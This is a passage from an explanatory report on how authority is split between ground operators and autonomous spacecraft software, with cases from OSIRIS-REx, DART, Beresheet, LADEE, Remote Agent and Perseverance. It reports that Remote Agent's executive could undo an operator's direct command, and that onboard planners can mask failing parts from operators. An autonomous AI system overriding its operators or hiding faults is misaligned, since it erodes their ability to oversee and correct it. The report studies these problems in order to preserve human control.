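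Operators on the ground have a better claim to authority over what happens after the engine stops. Designers could have limited the fuel NEAR used to steady itself and made it wait for operators once it reached the limit. This would have been dangerous if the spacecraft reached the limit while its solar panels faced away from the Sun. On APL's most pessimistic assumptions, a full battery could fall to the low-voltage threshold in nine minutes, while a message to Earth and the reply took 41. APL also found that the automatic responses, though wasteful, had kept the battery from discharging completely. A fuel limit makes sense only if the spacecraft can reach a stable attitude with its panels in sunlight before hitting that limit. Engineers can establish this by simulating the abort as thoroughly as the burn.

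The review board wanted NEAR to respond differently to excessive thruster use, and it wanted later spacecraft to have simpler safe modes. NEAR had 165 onboard rules, by Cancro's count, and in an emergency, control passed repeatedly between its computers. The board suggested that analog electronics might control a safe mode better than a computer. SOHO had a safe mode of this kind, but it failed because the hard-wired electronics needed a gyroscope that only a software function could restart.

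Even a safe mode that works properly can use propellant. SOHO's safe mode relied on thrusters, which also disturbed the spacecraft's orbit. After two later safe-mode episodes, the operators planned an orbit correction to compensate, according to ESA's *SOHO back out of ESR*.

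## OSIRIS-REx, DART and Beresheet: final approaches that the ground could not call back

NEAR's aborted burn delayed the mission by 13 months, but the spacecraft could try again. A final approach leaves less room for error because it ends in contact with a surface, often within minutes. Operators can prevent contact only if their command arrives while the craft can still turn away. If *H* is the last instant at which it can, the command must leave Earth by *H* − *t*, the last moment for recall. The operators also need a reason to send it, so the craft must have recorded the evidence by *H* − (2*t* + *w* + *d*). The craft must handle any problem that arises after that by itself, whoever holds formal authority over it.

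Operators therefore have to decide early where the craft should go and what should make it stop. OSIRIS-REx, a NASA spacecraft that collected a sample from the asteroid Bennu in October 2020, was programmed to abandon the attempt if it crossed a numerical limit. DART, which NASA deliberately crashed into a small asteroid in September 2022, steered itself for its last four hours. The operators of the Israeli lander Beresheet kept sending commands as it descended to the Moon in April 2019, and one of those commands led to its crash.

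### A probability that could stop the descent

OSIRIS-REx was 320 million km from Earth on the day it touched Bennu, according to project manager Rich Burns in We Report Space's *Sampling Success* (2020). At that distance a signal takes about 18 minutes each way. The spacecraft left orbit almost four and a half hours before contact and coasted down to a point called Checkpoint, about 125 m above the sampling site. Berry, Getzandanner and colleagues, in *Revisiting OSIRIS-REx Touch-and-Go (TAG) Performance Given the Realities of Asteroid Bennu*, explain that this path was "passively safe", meaning that if the spacecraft had not performed the burn at Checkpoint, it would have missed the asteroid.

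The Checkpoint burn put OSIRIS-REx on a course for Bennu's surface. *TAG Sample Collection* (2020), the mission's plan for the day, scheduled this burn for 22 minutes before contact. About 11 minutes later, the Matchpoint burn slowed the descent and matched the spacecraft's sideways motion to Bennu's rotation. The spacecraft then fell freely.

A command to cancel the Checkpoint burn had to leave Earth at least 18 minutes before the burn, and operators would have had to base it on data at least 36 minutes old by the time the command arrived. They could not use any report of the burn itself to prevent contact, because a signal's round trip took 14 minutes longer than the rest of the descent.

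During the descent, OSIRIS-REx estimated its position with software called Natural Feature Tracking. The ground team had built terrain models of patches of Bennu from earlier pictures, and the software used them to draw what each landmark should look like, as *The Use of Digital Terrain Models for Natural Feature Tracking* (2022) describes. The software matched these drawings to new camera images, updated its estimate of position and speed, and adjusted both burns. The spacecraft calculated these final corrections itself, using landmarks and a target that the ground had chosen.

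Engineers had planned to guide the descent with a laser altimeter and had required the spacecraft to land within 25 m of its target. When it arrived in 2018, they found Bennu covered in boulders, with no hazard-free site more than 8 m in radius. They improved the navigation and made the camera system the primary guide, but at the chosen site, Nightingale, the expected error was still about 8 m. Because they could not guarantee that the spacecraft would come down on safe ground, they gave it a way to detect when it was heading for unsafe ground.

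They uploaded a hazard map, which marked places where the spacecraft might strike a boulder if it tipped by up to 25 degrees during contact. Near the surface, the software predicted the touch point and the uncertainty of that prediction. It then treated the two as a probability distribution *p*(*x*, *y*) across the ground and calculated the share that fell on hazards:

**P(unsafe contact) = ∬ p(x, y) dx dy, over all hazardous ground**

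If the estimated probability of touching a hazard exceeded a preset threshold when OSIRIS-REx was 5 m up, the spacecraft would fire its thrusters and back away. A predicted touch point on safe ground could still trigger an abort if it was too close to a boulder. But a hazard could be so small that even a prediction centred on it would stay below the threshold.

Making the descent safer also made it less likely to succeed. Berry and colleagues give the probability of success as 1 minus the probability of an abort minus the probability of unsafe contact. Lowering the abort threshold reduces unsafe contacts but causes more aborts, including some of descents that would have ended well. To compare sites, the team set the threshold to give a 0.5% total chance of unsafe contact, half the permitted 1%.

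Burns and Lauretta (2025), in *OSIRIS-REx Operational Key Decision Points*, put the chance of an abort at Nightingale at just under 8%. The chance at the backup site, Osprey, was about a tenth of that, but Nightingale had more of the fine material that the sampling head could collect. A majority of the mission's divided planning board recommended Nightingale, and the two mission leaders chose it with the agreement of NASA's head of science. If the spacecraft aborted, it could return for another attempt, whereas a touch would probably disturb the landmarks it needed to navigate there again. The leaders therefore had good reason to accept a higher risk of an abort for a better chance of collecting enough on the first touch.

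The team rehearsed the descent to Checkpoint in April 2020 and to Matchpoint in August. SciTechDaily reports that the spacecraft first used the hazard map in the second rehearsal, although it turned back well above 5 m. So before October the team had tested the spacecraft's prediction in flight, but not a real abort at the decision height.

On 20 October the calculated risk stayed below the threshold, and OSIRIS-REx continued descending at 10 cm a second, reaching the surface nearly a minute later. *Autonomous Navigation Performance Using Natural Feature Tracking* (2022) reports that it touched down within 1 m of the target and 3.5 cm from the predicted point. Contact lasted about six seconds, according to NASA's *OSIRIS-REx Tags Asteroid Bennu Videos*. The operators were still receiving data from before the Matchpoint burn when the spacecraft was backing away.

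### Stowing a leaking sample early

The touch could not be undone, but the operators could still decide what to do with the sample. OSIRIS-REx could make up to three attempts, and the mission required at least 60 g of material. The operators had planned to photograph the sampling head, then spin the spacecraft with its arm extended to estimate the sample's mass from its effect on the spin. They allowed about 13 days before deciding whether to stow the head in the return capsule. The spin measurement had an uncertainty of 45 g either way, so the team wanted a reading above 80 g to be more than 90% confident of having at least 60 g.

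Pictures taken two days after contact showed plenty of material, but some of it was drifting out because a rock had wedged open the flap meant to keep the sample in. Burns and Lauretta report that more particles escaped each time the arm moved the head for another picture, so the planned measurement would have made the loss worse.

The leaders cancelled the spin and went straight to stowing the head. They did not know how much they had lost, but they estimated from the pictures that the escaping mass was small, even when multiplied by all the movements made and still needed. They also had no tests or models of a second attempt with the flap jammed open. NASA's science chief agreed to the early stowing.

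This decision belonged on the ground. Nobody had seen a jammed flap in prelaunch tests, so the spacecraft had no threshold for one. The operators could also slow the loss by keeping the arm still while they deliberated. The 18-minute signal time hardly mattered because the choice took days. Waiting carried some risk, because an unplanned safe mode could have left the head in sunlight and heated the sample. In September 2023 the capsule brought 121.6 g to Earth, twice the requirement. The escaped particles could not be recovered, and the operators had given up their best measurement of the sample's mass in space.

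### DART and the last useful command

DART's target was Dimorphos, a moonlet about 150 m wide that orbits a larger asteroid, Didymos. The spacecraft was about 11 million km from Earth at impact, so a signal took roughly 37 seconds each way. Operators had time to exchange messages with it during the last four hours, but they had already handed steering to onboard software called SMART Nav.

DART had to steer itself mainly because its target became visible so late. At the handover it was 87,000 to 98,000 km away, approaching at about 6 km a second, and according to NASA's *SMART Nav* it would not be able to see Dimorphos until around an hour before the collision. Navigators would have had to receive pictures, work out a new trajectory, check a burn and send it, then repeat this as the pictures improved. Most of that delay is *d*, so even a much shorter signal time would not have made it practical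 to steer DART from Earth.

SMART Nav found the objects in the camera's pictures, selected the right one, estimated the course correction and commanded the thrusters. Mark Jensenius, an engineer who worked on it, said it flew the last four hours "without any human intervention" in Johns Hopkins APL's *SMART Nav*. Controllers on the ground had prepared the approach so carefully that DART could comfortably have hit Didymos, which was visible much earlier than its moonlet. Their preparation improved the chance of hitting the moonlet, but it also meant that DART might have hit Didymos if the software had chosen the wrong asteroid.

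DART had no single altitude or burn after which a recall became impossible. Its last moment for recall depended on how quickly it could move sideways. Suppose the thrusters could accelerate it sideways by 1 cm per second squared. Moving 75 m, half the width of Dimorphos, would take

**√(2 × 75 m ÷ 0.01 m/s²) ≈ 122 seconds**

On that assumption, a command to make DART miss would have had to leave Earth about two minutes 40 seconds before impact. If the operators needed 30 seconds to decide, their latest picture would have been taken nearly four minutes before impact. Foust writes in *Applied planetary science* that Dimorphos grew from a single pixel into a recognisable asteroid only in the final minutes. The operators would therefore have had to decide before they could see much of the asteroid.

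DART's operators also had little to gain from a recall. The most likely failure was a miss. A command to turn away would have guaranteed one, and DART was travelling too fast to come back for a second attempt within hours or days. A late command could have been useful if the software had picked the wrong asteroid or failed to find one, but the operators would then have wanted to redirect the spacecraft, which takes more information than stopping it.

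DART hit Dimorphos on 26 September 2022, within about 25 m of its centre. Telescope observations showed that the collision shortened the moonlet's orbit around Didymos by 32 minutes, with an uncertainty of about two minutes, from 11 hours 55 minutes to 11 hours 23 minutes. The impact destroyed the spacecraft, and no command could restore the old orbit. NASA had planned for this years earlier by choosing a target that posed no threat to Earth and would pose none after the impact.

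### The command that restarted Beresheet's computer

The non-profit SpaceIL and the company Israel Aerospace Industries built Beresheet, a $100 million lander. It had two inertial measurement units, sensors that track acceleration and rotation, and needed only one to land. During the descent on 11 April 2019, one stopped working. Spaceflight Now's *Errant command doomed Israeli moon lander, officials vow to try again* places the first sign of trouble 14 km above the surface.

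The operators could carry on with the remaining unit and hope it would not fail too, or try to restart the other. They sent the restart command, which took little more than a second to reach the spacecraft near the Moon.

SpaceIL never officially published its final investigation, but the Davidson Institute, an Israeli science education organisation, later described its contents. Restarting one unit blocked data from the other, so the computer received no acceleration readings for less than a second. Its software classed this as a navigation failure and rebooted the computer.

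The reboot took less than two seconds, but it rolled Beresheet's only computer back to the software it was launched with. The team had stored its later corrections in working memory, which a reboot clears. The lander depended on those corrections, and without them the computer rebooted again. It went through about five reboots before the corrections loaded.

The reboots also shut down the main engine, which should have run continuously to slow the descent. To start again, the engine needed voltage from two sources, and only one worked after a reboot. Engineers had discovered this defect shortly before launch, too late to repair it.

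Accounts differ on whether the engine ever restarted. According to The Space Review, someone in the control room announced that it was back on. *5-6 attempts to restart Israeli moon lander's engine failed, investigation finds* (2019), a Times of Israel article on the preliminary findings, also reports that it restarted, but too close to the surface to help. The Davidson Institute writes that it did not turn on. SpaceIL's chief executive, Ido Anteby, said at a briefing reported by Hayadan that a fault in an electronic interface box had prevented the engine from returning to continuous operation. The engine could have fired briefly and cut out, which would explain the disagreement.

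The last readings showed Beresheet 149 m up and falling at 134 m/s. At that speed it would hit the Moon in just over a second, so it had probably crashed before the readings reached Earth.

The operators had a fast link but did not understand well enough what their command would do. Some of the dangers were already known separately. The computer had rebooted unexpectedly several times on the way to the Moon, and after each reboot the team had to upload its software corrections again. The engine's restart problem was also known. To foresee the crash, someone had to connect these facts with how the two sensors shared data, with about ten minutes of the descent left. The Davidson Institute reports that people in the control room objected to the restart shortly after the command, and that the team had cancelled several landing drills because of its workload. A drill might have exposed the problem,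 but only if it had included a failed sensor and a realistic copy of the electronics.

The restart was not unreasonable in itself, because the lander would have lost all its acceleration data if the second unit had also failed. But that failure had not happened, and the operators took an untested action while the lander still had what it needed. AP's *Israeli team* reports that SpaceIL said "things may have been OK" without the command, though it was still not sure. A rule written before the descent could have prohibited restarting one sensor while the other worked and the engine was running. The operators could still have tried the restart if both units failed, when they would have had less to lose.

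### Where to put the decision to stop

| | OSIRIS-REx | DART | Beresheet |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-way signal time | about 18 min | about 37 s | about 1.3 s |
| Who could still act a minute before contact | onboard software | onboard software, with very little effect | onboard software and operators |
| Likely result of stopping then | another attempt later | a miss | a crash |

A fixed abort threshold works well when engineers can measure and describe the danger in advance and the craft has somewhere safe to go. OSIRIS-REx met both conditions. Bennu's gravity is so weak that a burn of 70 cm per second was enough to leave it. A heavy lander close to the Moon needs its engine just to avoid falling, so it could be impossible for it to carry out the same instruction to back away.

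A recall deadline lets operators keep the option of calling off an approach for as long as possible, but that option is useful only if the important information arrives before the deadline. OSIRIS-REx's operators could call off the descent while the spacecraft was still on a path that missed Bennu. Recall could not protect against an error in the Checkpoint burn, so the spacecraft had to rely on its hazard map for the remaining 22 minutes.

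Of these arrangements, only live intervention can deal with a fault nobody foresaw. It can go badly, as it did with Beresheet, but removing it is also risky. In 2005 an earlier NASA spacecraft, also called DART, tried to approach a satellite in Earth orbit by itself. According to NASA, its designers gave it no way to receive commands from the ground because they thought this was consistent with a demonstration of autonomy. It used up its propellant too quickly and collided with the satellite. With a command link, operators would not necessarily have prevented the collision, but signal delay in Earth orbit would not have stopped them from trying.

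### Burns that continue through faults

Stopping a braking burn into orbit can be impossible to undo, so engineers often disable safe mode during the burn. Safe mode would interrupt the burn and turn the spacecraft away from the direction it needs to face.

LADEE, a small NASA orbiter that studied the Moon's thin atmosphere, entered lunar orbit on 6 October 2013. In *LADEE Preparations for Contingency Operations for the Lunar Orbit Insertion Maneuver*, Cannon, Berg and colleagues calculated how a late start to its first braking burn would affect the mission. With a five-minute delay, the mission could still meet most of its science objectives. With a 15-minute delay it could meet only its minimum objectives, and with a delay of more than 20 minutes it would not be worth continuing, because the spacecraft would have used too much propellant getting into orbit.

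Before the burn, the team switched most of the automatic fault responses to a "report only" mode. The onboard rules still checked measurements against their limits, but a violation sent a message to the operators' screens instead of putting the spacecraft into safe mode. The team also raised the control system's pointing error limit from 10 degrees to 180, which in effect removed it. It disabled the response that automatically closed valves on a leaking thruster, accepting the risk of a real leak for a short time so that a false alarm could not stop the burn.

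Some responses stayed active because the burn could not succeed without them. If the program that calculated attitude stopped responding, the computer would reboot, whereas in normal operations it would only report the problem. The team also changed the reboot behavior so that the spacecraft would switch on the equipment it needed and turn to the burn direction instead of entering safe mode. Operators could then command the engine to start.

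LADEE's operators were as close to their spacecraft as Beresheet's were to theirs, and they also planned to intervene live, but they had worked out the commands beforehand. If the engine failed to start or stopped early, they would run through remedies for all five likely causes without first finding out which was responsible. The remedies included resetting a circuit breaker, switching to a spare valve coil and sending the firing sequence again. Because these steps would interrupt a healthy burn, at least four of five separate signals had to show that the engine was off before anyone acted. A second systems engineer sat in the control room to watch for the faults they had planned for and recommend a response.

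The burn went as planned, so LADEE never tested these remedies in a real emergency. The preparations also created a risk, since software that avoids safe mode could be dangerous if left in place. The team therefore put the special startup instructions in a separate boot image and left the normal one unchanged. After the burn, the team restored the usual fault responses and set the computer to start from the normal image again.

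## From Remote Agent to Perseverance: revising plans that the spacecraft or an AI model has made

The operators of OSIRIS-REx and LADEE worked out what their spacecraft should do in each situation they could foresee. They could instead have sent goals, such as an hour of navigation pictures every day, and let onboard software choose the commands. Operators who send goals may later have to revise a plan they did not write and have not seen.

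In May 1999, NASA's Remote Agent, an artificial intelligence program, controlled the probe Deep Space 1 in two runs. The probe was then more than 96.5 million km from Earth, according to NASA, so a signal took over five minutes each way.

### From two goals to a stream of commands

According to *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000), the plan for the flight contained only two goals. Remote Agent had to spend an hour a day determining the probe's orbit and run the ion engine for at most 12 hours. An ion engine pushes very gently for long periods.

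A mission manager stored the goals and selected those for the next planning period. The planner then used a model of the spacecraft to turn them into a schedule of tasks. Determining the orbit required pictures of asteroids, so the planner got a list of suitable asteroids from the navigation software, scheduled the pictures and added the turns needed to point the camera. It gave each task a range of start and end times, so a short delay did not invalidate the rest of the schedule.

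The executive, which carried out the plan, broke each task into commands for the ordinary flight software. A diagnosis module called Livingstone compared those commands with sensor readings to infer which equipment was working. If a task failed, the executive tried another method or a repair that Livingstone recommended. If that did not work, it abandoned the plan, put the spacecraft into a safe standby state and requested a new plan that took the failure into account. For the most serious problems, the software stopped trying and waited for help from Earth, according to JPL's *Computer Program Assumes Spacecraft Command*.

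Cassini, launched in 1997, already had a limited ability to recover in this way. If its main engine shut down while it was entering orbit around Saturn, the software could switch to the backup engine, calculate how much braking remained and restart the sequence. But engineers had designed that response for a single event. *Mission Operations with an Autonomous Agent*, by Pell, Sawyer and colleagues, explains that Remote Agent's developers wanted software that could write a new sequence after any failure covered by its models.

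The executive treated a goal as a state to maintain for a certain time. If the goal was to keep a device on until noon and the device went off at ten, the executive would issue the commands to turn it on again. This is useful after a glitch, but an operator who turns the device off by direct command, without changing the goal, may find that the software has turned it back on.

### What the operators could change

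Pell and colleagues wrote before the flight, while they were adapting a prototype that had run entirely by itself in simulation. Operators wanted to be able to correct, limit or bypass the software. They could also no longer know exactly what the spacecraft would be doing when a command arrived, even if they had a copy of the current plan, because the executive chose the precise timing as it carried out the plan.

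The full design gave operators these options:

| Change sent from Earth | When it takes effect | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Add, edit or delete a goal | in the next planning period, unless operators force a new plan | the planner may drop a goal of low priority |
| Declare a device failed | at once, if the device is in use | the repair attempts may interrupt the current task |
| Declare a device healthy | in the next plan | if it is still broken, the software wastes time diagnosing it again |
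| Forbid the use of a device | in the next plan | the current plan may still use it |
| Abort to standby | at once | all current activities stop |
| Send a direct command | at once | nothing checks it against the running plan |

Operators could forbid the use of a device even if Livingstone classified it as healthy. If they saw signs that a data recorder was wearing out, for example, they could keep it out of routine work and allow it again for an important observation.

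Changing a parameter, which is simple on most spacecraft, could break a plan. If operators lowered the maximum turning speed halfway through a planning period, the next turn might take longer than the planner had allowed, and the executive would treat it as a failure. Pell and colleagues recommended sending such a change as a goal. The planner would then allow for the slower turns, and if the plan failed before the change took effect, it would reschedule the change. A stored file of commands was simpler to prepare, but the software would drop it if the plan failed.

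Operators could also reduce the planner's role by specifying some of the tasks themselves, sending a complete plan written on Earth, or returning to an ordinary command sequence. Pell and colleagues expected operators to begin a mission with sequences and hand over more of the planning as they gained confidence.

The flight version had only part of this design, but its formal objectives included letting operators on the ground change goals, send low-level commands and correct the software's record of the spacecraft's condition.

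Operators could also end the experiment with a single command, and so could the spacecraft's own fault protection. A small program in the ordinary flight software handled all communication between Remote Agent and the rest of the spacecraft. When it received the command, it cut that communication and then stopped Remote Agent. Like Spirit's crippled mode, this did not depend on the software that might be at fault. Nayak, Bernard and colleagues (1999), in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, say that this control was important in convincing the Deep Space 1 project that the ground could easily take back control of the spacecraft.

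The engineers set Remote Agent to respond to faults at slightly lower thresholds than the ordinary fault protection, so Remote Agent had the first chance to fix a problem. If it took too long, fault protection would shut it down and deal with the fault.

### An engine that should have stopped

Remote Agent's developers found and fixed more than 800 bugs in six months of testing on simple simulators. From January 1999 a board had to approve every further change to the code, and it rejected 18 of 66 requests, including six of the last ten. Any correction could introduce a new error, and the time left to test for one was shrinking. The board often preferred to leave a known bug alone and arrange the experiment so that the bug would not matter.

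The project also shortened the experiment. The developers had planned a cautious 12-hour run followed by a six-day run. The project limited the ion engine to about 12 hours of thrust so that the probe would stay on course for an asteroid encounter in July, so the developers replaced the six-day run with a two-day one. Deep Space 1 went into safe mode on 6 May, and the recovery took about a week. With only one week left for Remote Agent, the team skipped the 12-hour run.

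The two-day run began on Monday 17 May. Engineers soon noticed that the planner was searching for a plan in a different order than in ground tests, although conditions seemed nearly identical. The plan was correct, and they later found that the search order differed because the spacecraft had a slightly different file of asteroid targets from the one used in the tests.

The spacecraft was unlikely to develop suitable faults on schedule, so the team fed Remote Agent false sensor readings. In the first run, the readings indicated that the camera's power switch was stuck on. After repeated attempts to turn the camera off, the executive abandoned the plan and the planner produced a new one that left the camera on.

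At about 7:00 Pacific time on Tuesday, the team realised that Remote Agent had not commanded the ion engine to stop when expected. Telemetry from both Remote Agent and the spacecraft otherwise looked healthy, and the operators had no alarm to respond to. They knew what should have happened by then partly because they had rehearsed the whole two-day run on the ground.

Before stopping the experiment, the operators sent low-level commands through the executive until they had enough information about its condition. A radio exchange took less than fifteen minutes, so most of the delay was again *d*, the time to decide. The spacecraft was in no apparent danger, and an ion engine changes a probe's course slowly, so the operators had time to collect evidence that a shutdown might have erased.

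By late afternoon the team had found the cause. Two parts of the executive ran at the same time, and the programmers had failed to protect a short section of code in which the order of their steps mattered. If the steps happened in the wrong order, each part would wait indefinitely for a signal from the other. This deadlock had never occurred on the ground, despite thousands of opportunities. Two years earlier, researchers had found an error of the same form in Remote Agent's software, using a tool that systematically checks possible orders of events.

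The team quickly wrote a patch and designed a six-hour run to cover the remaining 30% of the objectives. They tested both overnight in about ten hours. The project accepted the new run but refused to send the patch because it had not been tested enough. The project considered the deadlock very unlikely to recur within six hours, and the team had prepared a procedure for meeting most of the objectives if it did.

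This was probably the right choice. The operators knew what the old bug looked like and could end the experiment with one command, whereas a hurried patch might have caused a failure they would not recognise. The same choice would have been harder to justify on a long mission, where the deadlock would have had many more chances to occur.

The second run began on Friday morning. When Remote Agent tried to start the ion engine, other software on the spacecraft failed to confirm one of the steps, so Remote Agent correctly stopped sending the start-up commands. After that, its record of the spacecraft's condition was wrong, but the error happened to be harmless and the run continued.

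The simulated faults also tested whether Remote Agent could distinguish broken equipment from a broken sensor, which it did correctly, according to a source quoted by McHale. In the last test, the readings suggested that a thruster valve had stuck closed. Livingstone could narrow the fault down to a pair of valves but could not identify which one was stuck. This did not matter because switching to a different set of thrusters would work in either case.

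JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999) accurately reported on 7 June that the experiment had met its objectives. These were a list of abilities to demonstrate, and the team met them in two short runs with engineers watching around the clock. The experiment did not test whether operators could leave such a program alone for months.

### Working out what the spacecraft did, and why

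Few later missions have produced such evidence. Onboard planning software has flown on Earth Observing-1 and the small space telescope ASTERIA, both of which orbited Earth. In *Modeling Considerations for Developing Deep Space Autonomous Spacecraft and Simulators*, Agia, Casadesus Vila and colleagues (2024) knew of no spacecraft that had operated with end-to-end autonomy in deep space for an extended part of its mission.

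JPL has studied what operators would need for such a mission. Castano, Rossi and colleagues write in *Operating Deep Space Autonomous Spacecraft* (2023) that onboard autonomy "transfers aspects of command authority from the ground to the spacecraft". The operators still decide what the spacecraft should try to achieve, but they no longer choose what it does next, so they lose a simple way to tell whether something has gone wrong.

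When a spacecraft follows a timed sequence, engineers can predict its condition fairly accurately and compare the prediction with the telemetry. An onboard planner may produce very different schedules after small changes in battery charge or camera images, and all of them can be correct. The planner can also hide a failing part. If a battery is losing capacity, the planner may move tasks that use a lot of power to other times, so the observations continue and the operators have less reason to check the battery.

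*Operations for Autonomous Spacecraft* (Castano, Vaquero and colleagues, 2021), an earlier paper from the same project, proposes a way to operate an imaginary mission to Neptune and its moon Triton. Before each flyby, scientists enter the observations they want, the conditions for making them and their priorities. They may request more than the spacecraft can do, since the onboard planner will skip the lowest priorities. Engineers specify what could vary, such as how long a task takes or how likely the camera is to fail. A computer then simulates the flyby thousands of times with a copy of the onboard planner and groups the results. The team adjusts the goals until it can accept the likely outcomes.

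After the flyby, operators look for the group of simulations that most resembles the telemetry. If the spacecraft skipped an observation, and so did a group of simulations in which the camera restarted, then a restart is a possible explanation to check. Operators need the simulations because the slow link that makes an onboard planner attractive also prevents the spacecraft from sending everything its planner used.

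Missing data is especially hard to interpret when the spacecraft reports that it found nothing. If the software searches for plumes of gas rising from Triton and detects none, there may have been no plumes, or the detection threshold may have been too high. Sending all the pictures would show which explanation is right but would take too much transmission time. Instead, the project combines the telemetry from many searches with models of the detector and of how often plumes should appear, then calculates which explanation is more likely. Operators can use the result to decide whether to suspect the threshold, though it depends on assumptions about a moon that nobody knows well.

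### Six people and an imaginary flyby

The project tested its proposals with six people over three days. Two belonged to the research team and already knew the scenario, and the other four worked on JPL missions. They played scientists, engineers and a mission planner, using mock-ups of the software, which a facilitator operated for them.

On the first day, the participants learned that the previous flyby had revealed an unexpected plume. Observing it again would conflict with the existing plan, and it might have disappeared by the time the spacecraft returned. They wrote a goal to photograph the plume only if the onboard software detected it again, then examined predictions based on 10,000 simulated outcomes and approved the plan. The results they later received showed that the spacecraft had found and photographed the plume. But the researchers had added a camera restart, which left time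 for only the less important of the two older targets. The participants had to work out what had happened and decide whether they still trusted the spacecraft.

They generally completed their tasks. They compared the groups of predicted outcomes with the results, and one engineer pointed out that, before the full data arrived, the predictions could suggest what the planner had chosen.

The predictions also changed how the scientists negotiated. They ranked the observations and argued about probabilities, whereas on a conventional mission they argue about which observations to remove from the plan. Adding the new plume reduced the chance of one scientist's observation from almost 100% to 70%, and that scientist felt the change had compromised it. The detailed simulations showed a 2% chance of completing all three observations, but the participants saw this only late in the process. One said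 that a team might otherwise have spent a month on "a lot of arguments and drama for nothing".

In their 2023 paper, Castano and colleagues conclude that the exercise largely validated the workflow and the tools. That is generous for a study with six participants, two of them from the team that designed it. The participants did not use working software or command even a simulated spacecraft over repeated rounds of planning and results. The 2021 paper calls for tests with conflicting goals, larger plans and several such rounds. The study is better evidence of what operators want to see than of whether they would notice a real fault that the planner had masked.

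Both papers recommend a new post, the autonomy engineer, for someone who understands both the onboard planner and ordinary operations and can explain each to people who know only the other. The post might also make it clearer who should lead when the planner does something unexpected. SOHO's operators lacked that clarity in their emergency.

### Perseverance between contacts

Perseverance, the NASA rover that landed on Mars in 2021, makes some of its own choices within a plan sent from Earth. Its team usually communicates with it through orbiters that pass overhead at certain times. The engineers must review a lot of data and finish the next plan before the day's last opportunity to send it.

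When the rover drives, the team supplies a destination or a series of waypoints and can mark areas to avoid. The onboard software maps the nearby ground with the rover's cameras and chooses a path around rocks and other hazards. Engineers can check why it chose that path only afterwards, by examining its terrain maps and calculated paths in a viewing tool called Caspian.

After a drive, the rover can also select rocks for its instruments to examine before anyone on Earth has seen the new location. Scientists set the selection criteria in advance. A wrong choice usually wastes some time and energy, and the team can request another measurement if the rover is still nearby.

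Another program, the Simple Planner, adjusts the schedule when activities run shorter or longer than expected. Without it, engineers have to leave a margin after each activity in case it runs long. The team specifies the activities and the limits within which the program can move them. Before sending a plan, the team runs many simulations to see how different durations would affect the day, as in the Neptune study.

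These powers are easier to delegate on a rover than on a probe making a flyby because, as Castano and colleagues note, a landed craft with a problem can usually stop and wait, while a probe cannot stop flying. If Perseverance can't find a safe path, it can stay where it is until the next contact. The team loses part of a day's driving but can choose another route.

### A route from an AI model on Earth

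In December 2025, Perseverance drove two routes whose waypoints came from a generative AI model. JPL reported the following month that the team had used Anthropic's Claude. The model analysed pictures from a camera on the Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter and data on the steepness of the ground, identified features such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and produced a continuous path with waypoints. Human planners normally do this work.

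The engineers then ran the drive commands through a virtual replica of the rover and checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables before sending anything to Mars. They also made small changes to the route. In one example from Anthropic, pictures from the rover showed a narrow corridor between sand ripples more clearly than the orbital images the model had used, so the rover drivers divided that part of the route into finer steps. Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December.

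The AI model had no authority over Perseverance. It planned the route on Earth, so engineers could reject or edit the route before sending it to the rover, and rejecting it would have wasted only planning time. Remote Agent's planner ran on the spacecraft, so its plan could take effect before operators had studied it. For rollback, where a plan is made matters more than whether a person or an AI model makes it. Remote Agent's designers also let operators run a copy of the planner on Earth and check its plan before sending it.

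A review on Earth is still limited by the data the reviewers have. The virtual rover could reveal a command that the real one would handle badly, but not sand that was missing from its terrain data. In the narrow corridor, the drivers had better pictures than the model. For more distant ground that the rover had not yet photographed, they would have had to rely on much the same orbital images as the model, and on the rover's ability to detect hazards as it drove.

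### Replacing a goal that is half finished

Goals seem easier to revise than commands because operators can change a few lines and let the planner work out the other changes that follow. If a mission launches late, for example, goals that depend on the launch date can move with it automatically, whereas engineers would have to correct the times in a command sequence. The planner also checks new goals. If operators request a picture, it adds the necessary turn and makes sure there is enough power.

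A goal is harder to revise once the spacecraft has started work on it. A probe near Neptune, for example, might have a goal to run its engine for 12 hours at times of its own choosing. The probe reports that it has completed five hours, and the operators now want eight in total. The report took about four hours to reach Earth, and the new goal will take another four to reach the probe. Even if the operators decide instantly, the engine may have run for anything from five hours to the full 12 by the time the new goal arrives. If the probe had been following a timed sequence without faults, the operators could have calculated how long the engine would have run.

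The wording of the new goal therefore matters. If the operators ask for "three more hours", the engine could run for anywhere from eight to 15 hours in total. If they ask for "no more than eight hours in total", the probe can check its own count of the hours and stop at once if the engine has already passed the limit. Remote Agent kept a count of this kind for its ion engine. Setting a limit on the total lets operators revise the goal without knowing exactly how long the engine has run. If it had already run too long, they would still have to find out by how much before they could plan a burn to compensate.

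The software's planning schedule can cause a further delay. In Remote Agent's design, a new goal that arrived just after the planner had started on the next period would be left out of that plan. Operators could force the software to plan again, but it would first abandon its current work and go into standby. During a flyby, they might lose an observation that the spacecraft could never repeat, so they would need to know what it was doing to judge whether the interruption was worthwhile.

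Operators can replace a goal most easily before work on it begins, or when the work has few lasting effects, as with a picture that the team can take again. When the work uses up something that the spacecraft cannot recover, operators need a limit that applies even if their revision arrives late. Pell and colleagues describe a fuel limit in which the ground could require the spacecraft to use no more than, for example, 10 kg in each planning period. The planner could not exceed that amount for any goal, so operators would know the most fuel that a bad plan could use before the next one began.

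## Written rules and proposals for spacecraft authority

Remote Agent's designers decided which powers the ground would keep for a single spacecraft, while standards settle some of these questions for many missions at once. The European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS) brings together ESA, national space agencies and industry associations. Its standard *Space segment operability* (2025) lists what operators must be able to do with an uncrewed spacecraft in flight. The standard is not law, and each mission selects the requirements that suit it and adds its own. A requirement in the standard therefore binds a manufacturer only if the mission keeps it.

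### The European standard

The standard grades routine operations into four levels. At E1, operators control the work in real time and the craft stores commands only for safety. At E2, the craft carries out a stored plan that operators wrote, as the Voyagers do. At E3, it also reacts to events and runs stored procedures. At E4, it replans its work to meet goals, as Remote Agent did.

The levels do not specify who can stop or reverse an action. Separate requirements cover that:

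| Power of the ground | What the standard requires | Clause |
|---|---|---|
| Switch an onboard function on or off | Possible for every autonomous function individually, and separately for normal and safe modes if the function works in both | 5.7.2f, k |
| Keep a function off | In normal modes, a function that the ground disables stays off until the ground enables it again | 5.7.5.2m |
| Disable automatic entry into safe mode | Possible, but "enabled" is the default, and a safeguard such as separate "unlock" and "disable" commands must prevent accidents | 5.7.5.6o–p |
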